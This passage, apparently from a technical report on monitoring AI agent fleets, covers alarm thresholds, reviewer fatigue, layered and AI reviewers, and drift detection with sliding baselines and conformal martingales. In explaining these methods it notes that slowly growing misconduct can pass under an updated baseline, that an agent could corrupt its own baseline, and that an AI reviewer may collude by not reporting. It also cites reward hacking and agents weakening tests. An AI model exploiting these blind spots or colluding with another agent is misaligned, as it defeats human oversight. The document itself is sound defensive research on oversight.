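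The comparison with the calibrated score on HotpotQA is somewhat unfair, because that method's false-alarm rate was only 12% when 40% was allowed. Some of the verifiers wrote their probabilities as text. If a verifier mostly uses a few round numbers, many trajectories share the same score, and there may be no threshold that gives a false-alarm rate close to 40%. E-valuator's ratio has fewer ties because it depends on the whole sequence of scores.

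### One calibrated threshold

In July 2026, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They tested two ways of choosing the threshold from a calibration set. One limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets, and the other, which is stricter, limits it with high probability.

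They compared this monitor with E-valuator on the same scores. On MATH, the strict threshold and the calibrated version of E-valuator detected about the same share of wrong answers. E-valuator detected more on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a language model, while the single threshold detected more on FineHarm, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses. The version of E-valuator based on Ville's inequality exceeded the allowed false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% for one of the two models tested on MATH.

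The single threshold also raised alarms earlier. On MATH, it flagged wrong answers about halfway through, while E-valuator took much longer. But Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the cases that each method caught. A method that catches extra, harder cases near the end will look slower by this measure, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. This might partly explain both the difference and the disagreement with Sadhuka and colleagues, who found E-valuator faster.

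A rule that uses only the latest score can rival a sequential test, probably because that score already reflects the accumulated evidence, much as CUSUM's total does. At each step, the verifier reads everything the model has written so far, so adding up its scores would count the same evidence repeatedly. A rule like CUSUM can help much more when the verifier sees only the current action.

A single threshold is also easier to deploy, because it doesn't need a classifier for each step or enough long trajectories to train one. But it treats a low score at step 2 the same as a low score at step 50, even if verifiers are usually less certain early on.

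Neither comparison covers false-alarm rates as low as the 10,000-agent company would need. The strictest limit Schirmer and colleagues tested was 5%, which would allow 5,000 false alarms a day. The failures in these comparisons were wrong answers and harmful text, not agents secretly misusing their tools.

In these experiments, the quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. Detection rates were close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier was a model trained to detect harm as each word appears. They stayed below 80% for every rule on the adversarial conversations, where the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

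Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the MATH verifier with a signal already available from the model, the probability it had assigned to its least likely word in each step. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to about 50%, and all the rules did substantially worse. This fits Lorden's formula, because a better rule can at most reduce the delay to log γ / *D*, while a better score lowers that limit by increasing *D*.

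## Who answers the alarms

Once a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to work out what the agent did and decide whether to stop it. Suppose the 10,000-agent company has two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms, and each alarm takes 12 minutes to check. They can check 60 alarms a day, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms a day.

### The alarm budget

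The company can treat those 60 alarms as a budget and choose the threshold to fit. With *H* reviewer hours a day, *m* minutes per alarm and *N* trajectories a day, the share of trajectories that can trigger an alarm is

$$\frac{60H}{mN}$$

For this company the share is 0.06%, so the threshold is the score that 0.06% of trajectories exceed. To lower the threshold, the company has to hire more reviewers or make alarms quicker to check, like the spear-phishing alarms that analysts could usually dismiss at a glance.

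A budget that fills every minute of the reviewers' time would cause long delays, because alarms arrive unevenly. If one reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 48 minutes before the reviewer opens an alarm. At 95%, the average wait is almost four hours.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Decision theory would start from the costs of the two errors instead. If *p* is the probability that a trajectory is harmful, an alarm is worthwhile when

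$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $1 million. An alarm is then worthwhile if the odds of harm are at least 1 to 50,000. One trajectory in 100,000 is harmful, so the monitor should flag any trajectory whose score at least doubles the odds of harm. The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that harmful trajectories score three standard deviations higher on average.

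| Cost of a miss | False alarms a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | 60 | 41% |
| $1 million | 4,200 | 90% |
| $1 billion | 72,000 | nearly 100% |

If a miss costs $1 million, the company should hire about 140 reviewers. They would cost about $83,000 a day and prevent about $900,000 in expected losses. By keeping two reviewers, the company is acting as if a miss cost $11,000, perhaps without anyone having chosen that figure.

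The cost of a catastrophic miss is hard to estimate because there is no record of past losses. One analyst could defend $1 million and another $1 billion, and the second figure would justify having people read most of what the agents do. Some of the harm might also fall on outsiders, whose losses the company has little reason to count. Managers can still run the calculation in reverse, to find the cost of a miss that their budget implies and ask whether they would defend it.

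The formula also assumes that reading a harmful trajectory prevents the harm and that the hundredth false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first. Evidence from hospitals and security teams casts doubt on both assumptions.

### Alarm fatigue

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with other signals, such as blood pressure, and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

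Hearing too many such alarms makes people less responsive to them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Their study counted alarms but didn't measure how staff responded, so it shows the conditions for fatigue, not its effects. About 11% of the alarms they checked were real, compared with fewer than 1% in the 10,000-agent company at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

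Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have a similar problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, 2024) collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, about 79,000 a day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (*99% False Positives*, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Twelve of the 20 surveyed agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed.

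The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. According to the interviews, most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly matched its rule but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. An alarm set off by an agent replacing a former employee's passwords would be a benign trigger too, if someone had approved the task. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent that alarm unless it also had a record of the approval.

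The interviewees weren't a random sample, and Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. But ignoring alarms can be harmful. In 2013, a new detector at the American retailer Target identified malware stealing customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

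### Missing what is rarely there

A reviewer who opens every alarm may still fail to recognise the real one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage scans for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

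For reviewers who read only alarms, the prevalence of real harm equals the monitor's precision. A precision of 1% therefore puts them in the harder of Wolfe's two conditions, and the false alarms may cause them to miss real harm as well as waste their time.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they thought patients were waiting for a result.

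Some researchers argued that most of the misses were hasty mistakes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and miss far fewer of them if they can correct a hasty answer. In later experiments with harder searches, this option didn't help. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in the title of their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

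*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, possibly because journals published striking results more readily. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%.

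Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So high overall precision may not be enough for reviewers to catch rare problems. If most real alarms are about agents weakening tests, a reviewer could become good at spotting weakened tests and still overlook a rare theft of data.

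These experiments used images, so the size of the effect may well differ for people reading agents' logs. But a log reviewer also has to decide how much evidence is enough, and has the same reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

### Planted test cases

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Planting known targets works better. Many countries require airports to use software that inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards, though mainly to train and check staff.

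Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students searching for a T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback to a block of 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more real targets, with almost no increase in false reports. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Planting fake data leaks would therefore probably help reviewers find real data leaks, but not sabotaged code.

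Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got less encouraging results when they compared planted cases with double reading, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. In their more realistic experiment, planted cases raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones. Only seven pairs of people did the initial double reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

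Planted cases also take up part of the alarm budget. If ten of the company's 60 daily alarms are planted, prevalence rises from about 1% to 17%, but the reviewers can read only 50 real alarms. The planted cases let the company measure how often its reviewers miss harm, which it can't learn from real alarms. It should be careful about giving reviewers feedback on the real alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets are rare.

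### Layered review

A company can save reviewers' time by running a cheap check on every trajectory and passing only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. If the first check wrongly flags 1% of harmless trajectories, the second has to examine about 1,000 a day instead of 100,000. If the second check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless trajectories and its errors are independent of the first's, reviewers get about one false alarm a day.

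But if the second stage also flags a tenth of the harmless cases that the first flags, the reviewers get 100 false alarms a day, which is more than they can read. The company should therefore test the second stage on harmless cases that the first has flagged. A test on ordinary work might not distinguish the two scenarios, because the second stage's false-alarm rate there could be 0.1% in both.

Layers also miss real cases, because a harmful case is caught only if every stage flags it. The table assumes that human reviewers miss 30% of the real cases they see, as the radiologists did.

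| Stage | Share of the harm it receives that it flags | Share of all harm still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector | 95% | 95% |
| Judging model | 90% | 86% |
| Human reviewer | 70% | 60% |

Later stages can't recover what an earlier one has discarded, so the first should have a low threshold. People can also undermine a layered system by passing on too much. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they reported many doubtful alarms to the customer because they feared being blamed for a missed attack.

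Another arrangement runs two monitors side by side and raises an alarm if either flags a trajectory. This catches more harm but adds their false alarms together. The main danger is that both monitors miss the same cases. If each monitor misses 10% of harm, the pair misses 1% when their errors are independent, but up to 10% when their misses overlap.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones is

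$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which here is about 3.5.

More capable judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and have that correlation, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge would therefore repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes. These judges were choosing between two responses, not monitoring an agent, but if the second stage repeated the same share of false alarms, it would pass on 600 a day.

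Using a different developer's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared substantially more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between developers as within one. They got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models. The mix also gave the most accurate majority vote on one dataset, but on the other, the three strong judges did better alone. Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one "decision model", a cheaper, faster type of judge. Passing cases from one type to the other brought only small gains.

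### Reading cases that raised no alarm

Disagreements between monitors can reveal some misses, but not misses that all the monitors share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models make the same error consistently, there is no contradiction to detect. Reviewing alarms doesn't reveal misses either, so to estimate how much harm the monitors miss, someone has to read a random sample of trajectories that raised no alarm.

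Suppose the monitor raises 60 alarms a day and 40 of them correctly identify an agent weakening a test. That is a precision of 67%, which looks excellent. The reviewers then read 300 random trajectories without alarms and find three more weakened tests. This suggests that the monitor misses about 1,000 cases a day and detects only about 4%. The sample is small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%, but even 16% would be poor.

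If only one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no harmful ones. The reviewers can improve their chances by sampling more heavily where harm is more likely, such as among trajectories that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each harmful trajectory by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50. A single harmful trajectory that had a 1 in 10,000 chance would therefore dominate the estimate. Every trajectory needs some chance of selection, both to keep the estimate unbiased and so that no agent can be sure its trajectories will go unread.

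Harm is even rarer in random trajectories than in alarms, so people who read random trajectories may miss much of it. Evans and colleagues suggested routinely auditing radiologists with planted cases, and the same method would work here. If reviewers find 70% of the planted cases, the company can divide its estimate of missed harm by 0.7, provided the planted cases are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

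### AI models as reviewers

Reading all 100,000 trajectories at 12 minutes each would take more than 3,000 people. An AI reviewer can read them all without losing focus. If it judges each trajectory separately, earlier false alarms don't affect its later verdicts. It can also explain an alarm in words, so a person can check it faster.

OpenAI's monitor shows how much work this can save. It raised only about seven moderate-severity alerts a day, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study with less favourable results. AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success, but they raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Their precision was therefore 40%, and it would be lower wherever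 reward hacking is rarer than in the study.

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may share the agent's errors. If an agent wrongly concludes that "clean up the PR" permits it to overwrite a project's history, a reviewer with similar training may read the instruction the same way and approve the overwrite. A human reviewer can misread it too, but probably for different reasons. Language models also tend to prefer their own output when judging. If the agent is deliberately misbehaving, a reviewer built from the same model might have the same aims and choose not to report it.

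AI reviewers are still useful despite these problems, since most alarms concern ordinary mistakes that a second look can catch. But human reviewers should also check trajectories that the AI reviewer cleared. At OpenAI's alert rate, the 10,000-agent company would get about five alarms a day, leaving its reviewers time to read 55 cleared trajectories a day. At that pace, they would take 15 years to read the roughly 300,000 trajectories needed to rule out a rate of one in 100,000.

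## When normal behaviour changes

The methods described so far compare an agent's activity with a fixed description of normal behaviour. But normal behaviour changes, and even a small change can make a threshold unsuitable. Suppose the 10,000-agent company's anomaly scores follow a normal distribution, and its threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or 100 false alarms a day. If a new kind of work raises every harmless score by half a standard deviation, false alarms rise to about 480 a day. If a change lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms fall to about 17 a day, but the monitor also misses more harmful trajectories because their scores have fallen too.

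### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the distribution of normal behaviour. It can be sudden, as when a developer replaces the model behind an agent, or gradual, as when a codebase grows and each task takes more steps. It can also recur, as when agents help prepare the accounts every quarter. A baseline built from last month's logs may contain no such work, so the company needs to keep older baselines and reuse them when the work returns.

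Statisticians also classify drift by what changes. In a covariate shift, the mix of activity changes, but any given activity is as likely to be harmful as before. For example, agents might start doing more database work. In a concept shift, the link between activity and harm changes. If the company makes a private repository public, an upload to it that used to be routine now leaks code, even though the log may look the same.

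Real changes often combine the two. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations change its symptoms.

### What moves an agent's baseline

Research on drift has traditionally dealt with changing inputs and labels. Xie points out that a deployed language model has more parts that can change, including the model itself, its tools, the documents it retrieves and its refusal policy.

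| What changes | Example | Does the company know when? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer updates the model under the same name | Not always |
| Tools | Agents get a new tool for replacing passwords | Yes |
| Users | The finance department starts using coding agents | Usually |
| Instructions | A new system prompt asks agents to run every test twice | Yes |
| Settings | The company shortens the model's reasoning to save money | Yes |
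| Memory | An agent remembers a shortcut and keeps using it | No |

An unannounced model update can be hard to recognise because behaviour may improve in one respect and worsen in another. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a model might make fewer things up but refuse more requests, or become warmer and more sycophantic, while its public name stays the same.

If the company knows the date of a change, it can start a new baseline on that day. But Xie warns that such a change may also invalidate old calibration guarantees. Certifying a false-alarm rate of nine in a million takes more than three days of the whole fleet's work, so a company that changed its agents' instructions every week would have no certified threshold nearly half the time.

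When an agent's memory changes its behaviour, there is no release date to mark the change. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before detectable drift, but that figure comes from a simulation, so it is weak evidence about how fast deployed agents change.

### Measured drift in language models

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found large changes on several tasks. Another group tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

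Kaplan objects that such studies do not report the smallest change they could have detected. Models answer differently each time, so two tests of an unchanged model will also give different results. A study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a misconduct rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

To measure this noise, Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task required, each phrased in six ways. Two rounds of answers from the same model typically differed by about three percentage points. The smallest real change the test could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many questions.

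Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. The table shows how much less often each model declined the extra resources than a copy trained only on correct answers did.

| Share of harmful training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points | – |
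| 50% | 1 point | 15 points | – |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points | 19 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points | 27 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points | 31 points |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model had already drifted by 30 points when 75% were harmful. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of this drift. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money could therefore see a large change in behaviour without updating the model.

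Readings from inside the model revealed the drift even when reasoning kept it from showing in the answers. But training on correct medical advice had already shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the harmful answers then did, without making the model's answers to these questions any worse. The internal reading therefore showed that the model had changed, but it didn't show whether the change was harmful.

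Training on correct advice alone also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Both figures are rough, since they come from only 35 questions and Kaplan had not planned the comparison. Kaplan also tested chat answers rather than actions and produced the drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary updates change what agents do.

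### Frozen and updated baselines

A company can freeze its baseline or keep updating it. A frozen baseline produces more and more false alarms as normal behaviour changes. Regular updates keep the baseline close to normal behaviour, but they also incorporate misconduct that grows slowly.

A common way to update a baseline is an exponentially weighted average, which gives recent days more weight than older ones:

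$$m_t = (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1} + \lambda x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is today's measurement, $m_t$ is the baseline after today's update, and λ is the fraction of the gap between the baseline and the new measurement that each daily update closes.

Suppose an agent reads an average of 100 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the monitor raises an alarm when the daily count is more than 30 above the baseline. The agent then starts to misuse its access and reads one more record each day than the day before. Each day, the baseline moves a fraction λ of the way towards the new count. If the count rises by *r* a day, the gap between them grows until it reaches *r*/λ, when the baseline rises as fast as the count. With λ = 0.25, the gap settles at four records, well below the alarm threshold of 30.

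After 100 days, the agent reads about 200 records a day and the baseline has risen to 196. The chance of an alarm is about 0.75% a day, compared with 0.25% for an agent whose behaviour hasn't changed. If the company monitors all 10,000 agents this way, it gets about 25 false alarms a day, so an alarm from this agent would be hard to pick out. If the baseline had been frozen at 100, the chance of an alarm by day 25 would have been about 90%.

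Suppose every agent reads one more record each day than the day before because the company is gaining customers. After 30 days, the frozen baseline flags half the agents, or 5,000 a day, while the updated baseline flags about 75. An agent misusing its access and an agent serving more customers produce the same numbers, so no rule that uses only one agent's count can tell them apart. Comparing agents with one another helps if only one is drifting, but not if a model update has changed them all.

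Helm and colleagues demonstrated both problems with five simulated agents that repeatedly asked one another questions. The answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. A control chart with limits fixed in an early period raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers, while a chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 rounds raised few.

They then made one agent reply with a meaningless phrase up to 75% of the time. When this behaviour built up over 10 rounds, the updated chart clearly detected it. When it built up over 800 rounds, the limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms. The slow change also steadily reduced the other agents' accuracy, which ended up lower than after the sudden change.

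Accumulating evidence with CUSUM doesn't solve this. The version designed for a shift of one standard deviation subtracts half a standard deviation each day, more than the example's gap of 0.4, so its total never builds up for long. A CUSUM with a frozen baseline would detect the rise, but it would also accumulate harmless drift. Helm and colleagues attribute the weakness to the baseline rather than the statistic computed from it. They prove that a chart with an updated baseline can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until the window fills with data from after the change. From then on, it raises alarms no more often than if nothing had happened.

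Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow adversary. Their theorems assume that normal observations are independent and come from one distribution, which was not true even in their simulation. Still, the customer-records example suggests that any solution will need information beyond the drifting measurement.

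Current practice favours updating the baseline. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and windows of a month or longer for stable ones. It warns that if the baseline is frozen at deployment, every day will eventually be flagged as anomalous.

The length of the window determines which error is more common. Because an average lags behind a steady rise, the agent reading one more record each day than the day before would stay 4 records above a seven-day baseline but 15.5 above a 30-day one. With the 30-day baseline, the chance of an alarm would be nearly 8% a day. But if a harmless change suddenly raised the daily count by 40 records, the 30-day baseline would typically keep raising alarms for about eight days, compared with two for the seven-day one.

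AWS also says that anomaly detection catches gradual drift that static thresholds miss. This is true only if the drift is fast relative to the window. A simple safeguard is to save old baselines and compare the current one with them every month or quarter. In the example, a reviewer would see that an agent's normal level had gone from 100 records to 196 and could ask why. Displaying anomalies alongside deployment dates, as AWS advises, would help answer that question.

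### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts the length of the window to the data instead of fixing it in advance. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) describes how it works:

1. Add the newest measurement to the window.
2. Look for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages.
3. If there is one, report drift and discard the older part.
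4. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows.

The threshold for "clearly different" comes from Hoeffding's bound, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to stray from its true value. For measurements between 0 and 1, with $n_0$ in the older part, $n_1$ in the newer part and *n* in total, the averages must differ by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

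where δ sets the sensitivity. The factor *n* inside the logarithm allows for the many possible places to split the window.

Suppose the company records whether each trajectory used the internet, and 20% of the 10,000 trajectories in the window did. If the share jumps to 30% and δ is 0.01, ADWIN detects the change after about 830 new trajectories. The whole fleet produces that many in about 12 minutes, but a single agent takes 83 days. To detect a rise from 20% to 21%, ADWIN would need more than 90,000 trajectories on each side of the split.

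ADWIN handles slow change better than a short fixed window does. Its window keeps growing while the data look stable, and *FLAME* (2024) notes that it can become long enough to reveal a long-term trend. However, *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) points out that some measurements from before the change can remain after the window shrinks, though the error in the average fades as new data arrive.

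Once ADWIN has discarded the old data, the new behaviour becomes the baseline. If misconduct caused the change, the company gets an alarm when the window shrinks, but no more unless behaviour changes again. Someone therefore has to investigate each change before accepting the new baseline.

### Conformal test martingales

ADWIN compares averages, so it can miss a change that leaves the average the same. A conformal test martingale uses the rank of each new score among earlier ones to test whether the scores are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. If behaviour has changed, the scores are not exchangeable, because unusual ones are concentrated near the end.

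The method first turns each score into a conformal p-value. This is the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If 1,000 scores have arrived and nine earlier scores are higher than the newest, its p-value is about 0.01. As long as the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

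The method then bets against that even spread. It starts with one dollar and multiplies its money after each p-value *p* by

$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where it chooses ε before seeing *p*. Setting ε to −1 bets on low p-values, 1 bets on high ones, and 0 places no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Nineteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would turn one dollar into more than 1,000. Since the bets are fair when nothing has changed, the money is an e-process and has the same false-alarm guarantee as any other.

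This guarantee requires exchangeability but no model of normal behaviour. The steps of a single task have a natural order, so the method suits whole trajectories better than individual actions. Even trajectories may not be exchangeable if the agent learns from earlier ones. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this loss of exchangeability in models that keep adapting after deployment and produce the scores used to monitor them.

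#### Harmless shifts

A conformal martingale responds to any change it can detect, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should instead test whether some measure of harm, which they call the risk, has risen. Their method computes an upper confidence limit for the risk before deployment and a lower confidence limit for the risk since then. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit remains valid however often the monitor checks it.

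In one experiment, a neural network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on images altered in several ways. Moving the digits within the image was the only alteration that consistently raised the error rate by more than the allowed 10 percentage points, although to a person it looked like the mildest. A test that detects any shift in the data would also have responded to alterations that the network handled well.

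This method only works if someone knows which cases went wrong. The 10,000-agent company could use it to track false alarms, because reviewers decide whether each alarm is real, but tracking missed harm would be much harder.

#### A contaminated reference pool

The other weakness is that new scores join the pool with which later ones are compared. Suppose an agent completes 100 normal trajectories and then starts to misbehave, raising its scores by one standard deviation. Compared only with normal scores, the new scores have an average p-value of about 0.24. After 100 harmful trajectories, half the pool comes from misbehaviour and the average p-value is 0.37. After 900, it is 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected when nothing is wrong. The evidence is strongest just after the change, so a martingale that doesn't raise an alarm early may never do so. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change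 detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives the exact formula for this mixture of old and new ranks.

This happens without anyone intending it. An agent that deliberately corrupts its own baseline is a further problem.

### Conditional martingales

In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) avoid contamination by ranking every new score against a fixed reference set. New scores are never added to that set, so misconduct does not come to look normal even if it continues for years.

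But a fixed reference set may be unrepresentative by chance. If its scores happen to be slightly low, normal new scores will keep ranking high, and a bettor could make money even though nothing had changed. The method therefore charges a fee for every bet, proportional to the size of the bet and to the uncertainty about the reference set. With *n* reference scores and 95% confidence, this uncertainty is

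$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

or about 0.043 for 1,000 scores. A shift is then detectable only if it moves the average p-value more than 0.043 away from 0.5, which takes a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. With 100,000 reference scores, a tenth of that is enough.

A bettor who loses a little on each normal score is slower to detect a change that comes late, because the bettor has to win that money back before the total can reach the threshold. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) simulated a shift of one standard deviation. The median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method was 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

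Their solution divides the starting dollar among many bettors, one for each possible time of change. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until it starts betting, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. After 4,000 normal observations, this version detected 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, as Saha and Ramdas also found for this kind of guarantee.

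*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference set fixed, but it derives the exact probability of each possible rank given the earlier ranks and bets against those probabilities. This controls the false-alarm rate, averaged over possible reference sets, without a penalty.

These methods compare new behaviour with a fixed reference set, so they will also raise an alarm when the company gains customers or changes the agents' instructions. They work better for behaviour that should stay the same, such as how often agents open files containing passwords, than for the amount of work agents do. Liu and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover gradual or recurring changes, although their detector did well on gradual ones in simulations.

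### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate changes in the mix of inputs from changes in how the system performs on them. It runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs. When it detects that they have changed, the other starts reweighting the older scores to match the new mix.

Suppose database tasks rise from 5% to 30% of an agent's work and always have higher anomaly scores than other tasks. An ordinary martingale would raise an alarm. WATCH would multiply the weight of each old database task by six and that of every other old task by about 0.74, so a typical database task would no longer look unusual. But if new database tasks scored higher than old ones, the weights would not correct for the change, and WATCH would raise an alarm.

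The two martingales together also suggest a cause:

| Inputs have changed | Scores still look unusual after weighting | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A mild change in the inputs |
| Yes | Yes | Inputs too different from anything seen before |
| No | Yes | A change in the link between inputs and outcomes |

WATCH adapted to a harmless change in the people covered by a medical spending dataset, while a standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms. On three datasets where the link between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. A company could therefore use WATCH for early warning and the slower test to check whether the measured harm had increased.

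WATCH treats a change as benign if a shift in the mix of inputs explains it, but such a change can still be harmful. If users began asking agents to copy customer data to outside servers much more often, WATCH could give old examples of such requests more weight and raise no alarm. In the experiments, WATCH monitored ordinary predictors rather than agents, and the correct answers were available.

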